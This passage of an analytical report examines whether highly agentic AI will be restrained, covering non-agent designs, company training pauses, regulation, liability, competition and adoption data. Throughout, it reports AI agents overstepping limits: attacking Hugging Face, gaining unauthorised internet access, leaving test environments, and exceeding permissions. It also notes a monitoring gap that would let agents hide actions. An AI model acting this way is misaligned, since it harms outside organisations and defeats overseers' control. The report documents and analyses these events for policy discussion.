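### Capable systems that aren't agents

Two proposals aim to make the search for an agent unnecessary. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that highly advanced AI could consist of many separate services, each doing a bounded task. To develop a medicine, one service might propose molecules, another predict which are toxic and a third plan how to manufacture them, with people choosing at each stage. Other services would develop new services when people needed them. Together, the services could do almost anything without including any system that pursued long-term goals.

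Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI is a proposal to keep general intelligence in one system but remove its goals. Bengio and colleagues divide agency into three parts: the actions open to a system, its goal-directedness and its intelligence. They restrict the first two. One component generates theories that explain the data, giving more weight to simple theories that fit it well. The other answers questions by averaging over the theories. If two equally good theories put the chance that a drug causes harm at 40% and zero, the answer is 20%. A system that settled on one theory might report that the drug is safe.

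Bengio and colleagues argue that a predictor would be enough for much of science. Suppose two theories are equally likely, and one gives a 90% chance of a positive result in some experiment while the other gives 10%. By the information formula used earlier for rewards, running the experiment provides about 0.53 bits of information about which theory is right. An experiment for which both theories give the same chances provides none. A predictor can therefore help people choose informative experiments without having a goal for the results. Bengio and colleagues also want to use it to check agents' actions and block dangerous ones.

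Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a formal argument that such a predictor is unlikely to develop a hidden goal. Training would record most text as "this person claimed X" instead of as fact, so that the system explains human goals without adopting them. It would also never reward an answer for what happened after someone used it, which makes the predictor consequence-blind in the sense discussed earlier. The chance that training produces a dangerous predictor then has an upper bound:

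P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, before training favours some over others. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated wrong answers, and that C is small because nothing in training selects for them. It does not measure R or C, and it sets requirements for sorting claims from facts without giving a finished method. The guarantee therefore depends on assumptions that nobody has tested on a large system.

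The main objection is that a capable non-agent is easy to turn into an agent. The 2025 paper describes how a user could do this by repeatedly asking the Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve some goal, having a scaffold carry out the answers, and feeding back the new observations. AutoGPT uses the same loop with a much weaker predictor. The Scientist AI could also provide the accurate world model that LeCun's design needs. Drexler's services have the same weakness because someone has to decide which service to use next. If software decides, the services become a group of models with a director.

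Bengio and colleagues accept that their guarantee doesn't cover agents built on top of the predictor. Their design puts any agency in separate code that people can inspect, and the predictor withholds an answer when it estimates that answering would be too dangerous. LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit, says in its statement *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that its current research includes agentic extensions of the system, so even people who set out to build a non-agent expect to want agents eventually.

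The proposals still have some value despite this objection. RL on long tasks might produce goals that the developers never chose, whereas a Scientist AI would have a goal only if someone added one, deliberately or carelessly. But if the predictor worked, it would make a highly agentic system easier to build, and people would still decide whether to build one. The designs can therefore support a social limit on highly agentic AI but don't provide a technical one.

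### Which limits would remain without RL

Most of the limits discussed for RL come from learning through a single score at the end of an attempt. A predictor in a loop doesn't need a lucky first success, because its training text already describes how people do many tasks, and a planner can search its world model for one. Dividing credit among thousands of actions is much less of a problem for a system that learns from each observation or copies each step of an expert's work. Proof that pass-or-fail rewards can't teach month-long projects would therefore rule out only one training method.

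Small errors can ruin a long task however a developer builds the agent. Extra checks help, but identical models may all make the same mistake, and a planner can rely on a faulty prediction. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found that coding agents typically wrote 1.6 to 2 times as much in failed runs as in successful ones. Those agents hadn't given up, but persistence didn't make up for failing to notice that they were on the wrong track. Still, METR's series shows no sign that the error rate has stopped falling.

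Slow feedback in unfamiliar situations looks more likely to be a lasting limit. If nobody knows whether a new crop will survive a drought, the answer isn't in any text, a world model can only give an uncertain prediction, and running more copies of the same model won't help. Someone has to plant the crop and wait, although better predictions would reduce the number of trials. People work under this limit too, and they still run farms and research programmes for decades.

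## Establishing what developers and governments restrict

None of the technical limits considered so far shows that highly agentic systems can't exist, so whether they are developed depends largely on whether people restrict them. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each paused parts of their training, OpenAI shelved a model it had planned to release, and European regulators gained the power to take models off the market. Most of these restrictions were voluntary or short, and few were aimed at agency itself.

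Approval rules limit what an agent is allowed to do on its own, but they don't reduce its capability. An agent trained to refuse hacking requests may still be able to run an online shop for a month. A restriction can keep highly agentic systems from existing only if it affects what developers train and stays in place.

### Pauses in training

OpenAI's first pause followed its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. On 18 August, Kahn (2026) reported that OpenAI had described a two-week training pause and additional security controls. The pause covered RL meant to prepare the company's latest models for release, and OpenAI also delayed its largest planned RL run until 28 August. The pause therefore stopped the kind of training most likely to make agents persistent. But the models kept what they had already learned, and a two-week pause doesn't limit the length or variety of tasks after training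 restarts.

Anthropic's summer pause was more selective. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that, after disclosing three incidents in July, the company stopped external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. For several weeks it also stopped using its higher-risk RL environments, simulated settings where a model practises tasks for reward. Most RL had resumed by 1 September. A model can learn to plan and persist in the environments that stayed in use, so the pause limited practice in dangerous settings more than it limited agency.

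Some people in the industry attributed both pauses to an open letter about pacing AI development, which the two companies had endorsed within hours of its publication. Both companies had paused only after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. Fortune (2026) quotes Roon, a popular commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI: "Next time let’s do it proactively before there’s any absurd loss of control events."

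OpenAI's September pause was also a reaction. One of its research models had gained limited internet access that the company hadn't given it. This time OpenAI stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost". According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of their own restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted between six and eleven days, since the model gained access on 20 September and OpenAI had announced the pause by the 25th.

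OpenAI decided when to stop, which repairs were enough and when to start again. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but according to The Straits Times, neither organisation had verified this. Outsiders therefore don't know how much safer the pause made later training.

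No incident prompted Anthropic's next step. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he will extend the delay if safety and security haven't improved enough by then. Nothing obliged Anthropic to delay. Firstpost reported that earlier in the year the company had weakened a pledge to halt work on new models that outpaced its safety measures.

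The company is using the delay mainly to protect its models from theft and to improve their alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what people intend. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety projects, mostly from the teams for RL, pretraining and running finished models, and is now moving more than 100 others. It is also revising its RL environments, which could matter more for agency than the delay does. If the old environments rewarded models for getting around restrictions, better ones could produce agents that persist with a task but stop when a restriction blocks them.

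A six-week delay is fairly small compared with the pace of progress. Faisal reported that models' time horizon, the length of the tasks they can finish, doubles about every 3.6 months. If that rate held and the delay pushed all of Anthropic's progress back by six weeks, its models' time horizons would be lower by a factor of 2^(1.4/3.6), or about 1.3. An agent that would have had a 40-hour horizon on a given date would have one of about 31 hours. This probably overstates the effect, because Anthropic is continuing its smaller research projects and can keep improving its existing models.

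Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it won't use the model in research meant to make the next generation more capable. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that staff can still use the model for safety and security research, provided the company has found it safe for internal use. The rule gives people two weeks to study an agent before it works on its own successors.

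### Proposals to limit capability

On the day Anthropic announced its delay, OpenAI proposed a limit on AI capability. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, want AI companies to agree on how far superintelligence, meaning AI more intelligent than people, may exceed human ability. The limit could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. At each threshold, a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before going further. OpenAI argues that people could be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding.

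OpenAI's proposed limits on AI don't restrict anything yet. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

It does suggest a measure, *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

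N is the number of tokens in the text, and p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A model that gives every correct token a 25% chance has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. If it gives them a 50% chance, its perplexity is 2, which is better. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ.

Perplexity is much better suited to tracking pretraining than to measuring agency. RL can make a model more reliable at each step of a long task, as in the earlier 100-step example, without improving its ability to predict documents, so its perplexity need not fall. Giving it a scaffold with better tools wouldn't change its perplexity either. A limit on perplexity alone would therefore restrict pretraining, where the model gains its knowledge, but leave developers free to build more persistent agents from the pretrained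 model.

OpenAI would use perplexity together with other evaluations, which could fill this gap if they included long tasks. Someone would also have to decide what counts as human level, because a person who runs a company well may be bad at predicting the next word in a document.

The proposed test for the first threshold has more to do with agents. OpenAI wants it to depend on *monitorability*, or whether people can still follow what a model is doing. That test could rule out agents that conceal their actions, but an agent that pursued a goal for weeks and left a clear record might pass. The Hugging Face attack would be hard to classify, because investigators could read much of the agents' reasoning afterwards, but OpenAI hadn't used it to stop the attack in time.

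Developers in other dangerous industries often demonstrate safety with a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular setting. For a coding agent, the main claim might be that it can't reach computers outside its test area. The evidence might be that other agents tried to break out and failed, but this would support the claim only if those agents were at least as skilled as the coding agent.

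OpenAI has also called for safety documentation before frontier RL runs. A safety case written just before release would have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents that carried it out were taking part in an internal evaluation. But requiring documentation restricts a developer only if someone else can read it and refuse permission for the run.

Amodei wants the law to provide that power in the United States. In an earlier essay, Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared political institutions to a tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* that takes a whole day to say hello. Anthropic published a regulatory framework with it that called for binding audits of frontier models, according to The Decoder. His November essay sets out five principles for legislation that would apply to companies at or near the frontier:

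- They would assess a model's risks before training it, before using it internally and before releasing it, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models and audit companies, and regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.
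- A company would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and the regulator could extend the wait.
- Regulators could stop training or deployment of a model that reached a certain level of capability without meeting the safety standards for that level.

The second and fifth principles would let a regulator stop a highly agentic system before it is built. The fourth targets *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems develop their own successors without human involvement. It would delay one route to more capable agents for several times as long as Anthropic's 14-day trial does. None of the five principles limits how long an agent may work alone or what it may do without approval.

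The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of this but doubts that it would really constrain companies. A company could meet the rules with a risk report that reveals little. The major companies already test models before release, so requiring tests adds something only if a bad result has consequences. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit independent evaluators, but thezvi says neither has given them the full access an employee has, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

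Other critics, including Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, want to prohibit some systems. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that their bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI. Amodei rejects stopping or pausing development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. If Congress passed the ban and it worked, it would be a much firmer limit than any company's pause. But it might still permit highly agentic systems, since an agent could run a long project by itself without being better at it than a person.

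### Holding back a release

The clearest case of a company withholding an agent is GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release it publicly in October but halted the release on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns. In internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within its permissions. OpenAI said it had to weigh the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

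This decision comes closer to restricting agency than a ban on a dangerous topic would, because a system that aims only to finish its task can treat a missing permission as another obstacle. But OpenAI objected to the unauthorised actions, not the persistence, so a successor that worked just as long and respected its limits would presumably be acceptable. The decision is also some evidence against technical limits on agency, since the model's fault was doing too much.

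The Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as slowing the release of frontier models without stopping it. Anthropic postponed the general release of some advanced models that hadn't met its standards for more capable systems, and limited internal use of one model during testing. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that the company also announced two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November.

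Governments have so far done less than the companies to stop particular models. On 29 September six AI and chip companies signed a commitment at the White House covering internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The Common Dreams opinion piece *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* stresses that the commitment is voluntary and nonbinding. A company that broke it would face embarrassment and perhaps political pressure, but no penalty under the agreement.

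California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, but it doesn't let the state block a model for being too capable. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. These laws make it harder for a company to ignore its own safety policy unnoticed. The disclosures may reveal less than they seem to, however; thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote one framework for California's law and keeps a separate policy for its real decisions.

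The European Union has gone further. Since August 2026 its AI Office has been able to ask providers to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. The journalist Joana Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the European Commission has sent its first formal requests for information on how providers protect their models, whether they allow independent testing and how they monitor models after release. A recall would bind the company, but only for that model and only in the EU market. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin points out that a provider can respond by shutting down one model and switching to another.

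Lawyers also disagree about whether these powers cover a model that is still in testing. The Commission says a provider's duty to manage serious risks, including loss of control, starts with the main pretraining run. But Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel describes the AI Act as product legislation, built around placing something on the market. A power to recall products is poorly suited to the Hugging Face attack, because most of the agents were instances of a model that OpenAI never intended to release.

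OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices match the California and EU rules. It covers the models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally, where the risk is that they get around oversight. However, Joana Soares reports that OpenAI failed to file a report the AI Act required after its models left a test environment in May and interacted with RubyGems, a site that distributes software.

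### Tools, access and approval

Restrictions on access often take effect faster than restrictions on training, because a company can impose them on a model it already has. When OpenAI resumed training in October, it barred internet access. If such a block holds, an agent can't attack distant companies, but it can still learn to plan and persist on tasks inside its sealed environment. Pandit suggests that EU regulators could demand a similar block until a company has fixed its safety problems.

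Anthropic now requires staff to train and run its most sensitive models on computing clusters with tightly restricted access. This mostly protects the models from theft. It could keep other groups from stealing a highly agentic model, but it doesn't limit how agentic Anthropic's own models are.

In Britain the debate has been about how much access and freedom to give a product people already use. The UK launch of Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, led several regulators to explain how existing law applies to such agents. On 16 November the forum that coordinates the competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators wrote to ministers that it expects companies to talk to regulators early, meet the legal requirements before launch and check later changes against them, according to The Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026).

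On 24 November the competition regulator confirmed that Meta had amended its consumer terms after discussions, and said it would keep reviewing how Muse works and how Meta presents it. Meta also agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting arrangement with the data protection regulator. The consumer, financial and data protection laws behind that arrangement are binding.

These laws apply to what an agent does rather than how agentic it is. An assistant that explains a household's spending may need no financial licence, but if an update lets it recommend loans, the provider may be acting as a credit broker. An agent that reads its user's inbox also processes information about people who never signed up for it. The Legal 500 advises businesses to specify in their contracts which updates need approval, including any that removes a human confirmation step. A shop might let an agent check an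 order's status but want a separate review before it can request refunds.

No British regulator has banned AI agents from acting alone, but each additional freedom a company gives an agent can require another legal assessment. This requirement comes close to a legal check on autonomy. The cost of the assessments may lead companies to keep some approval steps that the agent no longer needs.

The EU's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Developers must design these systems so that a person can oversee them effectively, override their decisions and stop them. These duties don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. They also depend on how people use a system, so a coding agent that works alone for a week may fall outside them, even if it is far more agentic than a program that ranks job applicants.

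*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), by Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face, makes the most direct proposal to limit autonomy. It ranks systems by how much control people hand over. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what the surrounding program does next. At the next three levels, the model chooses first between paths that a person wrote, then how to use tools, then whether to take another step. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code without human constraints.

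Mitchell and her co-authors then compare benefits and risks at each level and argue that the risks to people grow as people give up control. Unlike a chatbot, an agent that misreads a request may delete files or send a message before anyone sees the mistake. An agent also needs more access to be useful, so a mistake or an attacker can do more damage. Mitchell and her co-authors find no clear benefit of full autonomy that would justify these risks, so they recommend building agents that leave people some control.

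One example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People checked other warning systems and found the error. A fully autonomous system might have responded before anyone could check.

The argument is strongest for actions that nobody can undo. It is harder to apply to ordinary work, because risk also depends on what an agent can access. An agent that writes its own code on an isolated computer may be safer than one that uses only approved tools but has access to a bank account. Human approval can also provide little actual control, as with the engineer who approved four hundred commands in a week.

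The line that Mitchell and her co-authors propose also differs from the working definition of a highly agentic system. Their line depends on whether people can still constrain the system, while the definition depends on whether it can manage without step-by-step direction. An agent that ran a project for a month, with a person able to stop it at any time, would be highly agentic but arguably not fully autonomous. Such agents might remain legal even if every government adopted the proposal.

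### Responsibility after harm

The last kind of restriction lets a company build and release an agent but makes it pay for any damage the agent causes. This already matters in practice, because OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents.

Suppose a shop's agent handles 10,000 refunds a month and saves $2 on each by acting without approval, or $20,000 in total. If one refund in 5,000 goes wrong and costs the shop $15,000, the shop can expect to lose $30,000 a month, so it should keep a person approving refunds. If the error rate falls to one in 20,000, the expected loss is $7,500 and the shop has reason to let the agent act alone. Liability therefore restricts unreliable agents more than agentic ones, and the restriction weakens as agents become more reliable.

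Restrictions on AI agents work only if the law holds someone responsible. The UK's financial regulator says firms remain responsible for their own obligations when they rely on another company's agent. Gori notes that a manufacturer in the EU can argue that it lost control of a product against its will. He questions whether that argument should be enough for an AI developer, or whether regulators should look at what the developer did to prevent the loss of control.

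Amodei wants any new American law to leave existing liability in place. A company that failed to take reasonable care would have to pay for the resulting harm even if it had followed every AI regulation. He also wants states to be free to pass stricter safety laws in most areas. Thezvi agrees with him on both points and also agrees that liability can't ensure safety by itself.

One reason is that some harms are too large to pay for. The opinion piece in Common Dreams argues that insurance and compensation funds depend on a company being able to make amends afterwards, which is impossible after a catastrophe. It called for Congress to postpone Anthropic's public share offering until there was a licensing system for frontier AI. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November with no such system in place.

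Courts can also order a company to stop before any harm occurs. *Страх от загуба на контрол* links to a report of a lawsuit that seeks to halt AI development at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Such an order would restrict agency far more than damages would, but the lawsuit restricts nothing until a court grants the order.

### The restrictions side by side

The table covers the position at the end of November 2026.

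| Restriction | Kind | Force | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Training (RL) | Voluntary | Two weeks |
| Anthropic's summer pause | Training (higher-risk RL environments) | Voluntary | Several weeks for most RL |
| OpenAI's September pause | Training and evaluation | Voluntary | Six to eleven days, ended 1 October |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Training | Voluntary | At least six weeks, to January 2027 |
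| Anthropic's wait before using new models to improve successors | Access | Voluntary trial | 14 days per model |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Release | Voluntary | Open-ended |
| OpenAI's bar on internet access in training | Access | Voluntary | From 1 October |
| White House commitment | Company controls | Voluntary | From 29 September |
| California's transparency law | Disclosure | Binding | Ongoing |
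| EU powers to restrict, withdraw or recall | Release | Binding, but unclear for models in testing | From August 2026 |
| EU human-oversight duties | Approval and control | Binding for high-risk systems | From December 2027 at the earliest |
| UK regulators' oversight of Muse | Access and consumer terms | Existing law binds; monitoring is voluntary | Ongoing |
| Liability for harm | Responsibility | Binding through the courts | Ongoing |
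| OpenAI's capability limits | Training | Proposal | Would change as safety improves |
| Amodei's federal legislation | Training, release and access | Proposal | Includes a wait of 60 to 90 days per model |
| Casar and Sanders' ban on superintelligent AI | Training | Bill | Permanent |
| Mitchell and co-authors' case against full autonomy | Training and control | Proposal | No end date |

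## Weighing demand and competition against restraint

Developers can lift their voluntary restrictions whenever keeping them becomes too great a disadvantage. A social limit on highly agentic AI will therefore last only if developers lose little by abstaining or if someone else deters them from building it. Many writers on AI doubt that either will happen, because users want agents and developers compete to supply them.

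### Why tools tend to become agents

Karnofsky pictured advanced AI as a tool that displays the best plan and leaves a person to carry it out. Branwen's reply, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, to show what that person costs. Suppose a process takes one unit of time, a human supervisor accounts for a share h of it, and the machine's part then becomes s times as fast. The process now takes

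time = h + (1 − h)/s

In Branwen's example, a person supervises a share-trading program and accounts for half the delay, so speeding up the program can never make the whole process more than twice as fast. A rival without a supervisor starts out twice as fast, taking 0.5 units of time instead of 1. Once both programs run ten times as fast, the rival takes 0.05 units instead of 0.55, making it 11 times as fast. The speed disadvantage of supervision therefore grows as the AI improves.

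Supervisors can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Branwen, teams increasingly lost because the human made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square.

Chess players could learn this quickly because every game has a clear result, but a company that removes its supervisors may save money for years before a rare, expensive mistake shows why it needed them. Branwen mentions the trading firm Knight Capital, whose faulty software lost more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012. He takes it as a sign that trading firms can't keep many people in the loop, but it also shows why a firm might want them.

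Branwen also argues that acting helps a system learn. Suppose a bug appeared somewhere in 1,024 successive versions of a program. An agent that uses each test result to halve the remaining range will find the first faulty version in ten tests. Someone who had to choose all the tests in advance would need 1,023 to be sure of finding it. Branwen notes that in statistics, choosing measurements based on earlier results can improve on spreading them evenly by 50% or more.

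But a tool could recommend each of those ten tests and leave a person to run them. It would learn just as much, but more slowly, so in this case the argument about learning is really an argument about speed. The argument about learning is stronger when a system has to make thousands of choices. Developers can also give an agent that experience in sealed training environments, without any customer's permission. So even if users insisted on approving everything, developers would still have a reason to train systems that can act without approval.

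Carlsmith describes the incentives more cautiously. The main one is that planning is useful for work such as running a business or a series of experiments, which involves choosing actions for their results. Training a general agent may also be the cheapest way to automate many different tasks. Carlsmith compares this to a world where the only cheap tables are made of flammable wood. People there would have an incentive to make flammable tables even if buyers would pay just as much for safe ones. Planning could also arise as a by-product in a system trained for something else.

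Carlsmith also gives reasons for doubt. Translating a document or classifying a protein doesn't seem to require planning, and people who predicted that AI would need some human ability for a task have often been wrong. A company could also divide its chief executive's planning among several systems and have a person check that the plans are legal. He thinks this could be a useful safeguard, but expects pressure to automate the person's part as the other parts get faster.

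The comparison with flammable tables fits RL well. Developers currently make coding agents more reliable by rewarding them for finishing long tasks, which may also make them more persistent. If so, a company can't easily sell reliability without persistence, whatever its customers think of agency.

### When one developer's restraint fails

Some AI safety writers argue that a cautious developer can't solve this by holding back. If the leading company avoids training on long tasks, a rival can do that training, use the resulting agents to speed up its research and take the lead. The cautious company could ask the government to restrict everyone, but if the restrictions are weak, a third developer will build the system anyway.

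How convincing this is depends on what each developer gains and loses, which a simple game can show. Two developers each choose whether to build a highly agentic system or hold back. The scores below are invented and stand for everything a developer cares about, including profit and safety. L is the extra cost a developer expects if it builds, such as damages, fines and lost customers.

| Choices | L = 0 | L = 3 | L = 5 |
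|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 each | 6 each | 6 each |
| Only one builds | Builder 8, other 0 | Builder 5, other 0 | Builder 3, other 0 |
| Both build | 4 each | 1 each | −1 each |

When L is 0, building is better whatever the other developer does. It scores 8 instead of 6 if the other holds back, and 4 instead of 0 if the other builds. Both therefore build and get 4, though each would get 6 if both held back. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, and a developer that holds back alone gets 0 while the other gets 8.

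When L is 3, a developer that expects the other to hold back should hold back too, because that scores 6 and building scores 5. One that expects the other to build should also build, since 1 is better than 0. This is a *coordination game*, in which both holding back and both building can last once each side expects it. If p is the chance that the other developer holds back, holding back scores 6p on average and building scores 5p + (1 − p), so holding back is better when p is above 50%. When L is 2.5, p has to be above 75%. When L is 5, holding back is always better, so neither developer has to trust the other.

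In the coordination game, verification helps by letting each developer see that the other is keeping its promise, which raises p. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer gains by breaking its promise even if it sees the other keeping theirs, so verification helps only if it leads to a response. Suppose inspectors catch a secret project early with probability q, and the other developer then builds too, so the cheater gets 4 instead of 8. Cheating is then worth 8 − 4q on average, which is less than the 6 from keeping the agreement when q is above 50%. An agreement can therefore hold even when L is 0, if inspectors catch more than half of secret projects early.

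That result depends on the other developer having time to catch up. If agents accelerated AI research so much that the first developer's lead became permanent, a late discovery would be worthless. This is one argument for Amodei's proposal to make companies wait before they use a new model to improve the next one.

Agency is also hard to inspect. A large data centre is easy to find, but it is much harder to tell from outside whether its chips are training a model on week-long tasks or answering customers' questions. A better scaffold can make an existing model more agentic without any training run. And an agreement must cover more than two developers. If ten developers each have an independent 90% chance of keeping it, the chance that all ten do is only about 35%.

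### What could make building expensive

The strongest case for lasting restraint is that customers, courts and regulators already penalize careless use of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides based on a paper and book project with Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan distinguishes between inventing a method, developing it into products, and the spread of those products. Language models are an invention, and an AI code editor is a product. People then have to adopt the product and adapt their work to it. He sees a big gap between models and products, and warns that testing a model doesn't tell us whether a product is useful.

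Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that people and institutions limit how fast this can happen, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work around it. On this view, an agent might be capable of running a hospital department long before any hospital let it.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that adoption is slow in safety-critical fields and that capable systems can be unreliable, but argues that they use these points to understate AI's impact. Their argument is also weak grounds for predicting that highly agentic AI won't exist, because AI companies are among the first users of their own agents and need far fewer outside approvals than a hospital does. Slow adoption elsewhere limits how much autonomy people give AI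 systems, but it doesn't stop a company from building a system that could use more.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't propose stopping such systems either. In May 2026 they published a second essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, through the Knight First Amendment Institute. It sets out the downsides of extraordinary measures such as restricting what companies can release. They would rather make society more resilient to harm, though they acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to pay for this.

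Liability is the most direct way to raise L, and self-driving cars show how it can work alongside regulation and public anger. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and Uber sold its self-driving unit two years later. California suspended Cruise's permits in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian along the road. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding its robotaxis the following year. Waymo, which had a better safety record, kept expanding. The pressure removed two developers from the market but left the technology in use, and, like the shop's refunds, it favoured the more reliable systems.

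### What people let agents do

Weak demand could also hold agents back. Shoppers are much more willing to take an AI's advice than to let it spend their money. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026), a law firm's summary of work by British regulators, cites a survey in which 66% of consumers trusted AI to compare prices but only 11% trusted it to place an order. PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* also reports that more than half of consumers would let an agent search and compare products, but only 6% would let it buy something on its own.

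Other surveys had somewhat different results, partly because their questions were different. EMARKETER's *Brands have a bigger AI opportunity in discovery than transactions* reports that 24% of American adults were comfortable with "AI-powered payments", which could include payments they approve themselves. Chain Store Age's *Consumer use of Agentic AI shopping assistants lags interest* reports on surveys by the logistics company Radial, in which 58% of consumers were open to placing orders through an AI assistant, but only 6% had done so and 53% would want to approve each purchase first.

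*Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent* (Hale, 2026) describes an Accenture survey in which one in ten consumers already trusted agents to complete transactions without approval. The survey also found that 74% trusted a personal AI agent more than their best friend, which suggests that stated trust only loosely predicts what people will do.

Low trust may not last if agents become more reliable. Lewis Silkin cites another survey in which 60% of consumers said they would stop using a shopping agent after one mistake. If an agent gets one order in 100 wrong, about 40% of its users will have seen a mistake after 50 orders each. If 60% of those users leave, the agent loses about a quarter of its users, compared with about 3% if it gets one order in 1,000 wrong. But consumers worry much more about payments they can't undo, so companies may have to keep asking for approval of those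 payments even when mistakes are rare.

Data on what people actually do comes mainly from programmers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default asks for approval before each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Anthropic reads this as trust growing gradually, though people who trusted the agent from the start may also have been more likely to keep using it.

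Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops.) They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This control is weaker in one respect, because someone watching may notice a harmful action only after it has happened. But it may work better than approving hundreds of commands without reading them.

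The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, then fell back somewhat. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. The company concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they use in practice. It also found that between August and December 2025, as the agent's success rate on its own staff's hardest tasks rose, staff interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

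Outside Claude Code, the same study looked at nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. But oversight was thinner on longer and harder work, with people involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic couldn't see whether anyone checked the agents' work later. The data ends in early 2026, so it predates the models involved in the summer's incidents.

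Large firms are adopting agents fastest. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June, found that 40% of organisations with revenues of at least $1 billion were scaling up agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. The share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Even in IT, where this was most common, only 12% of all organisations had reached that stage. These figures don't measure how freely the agents act.

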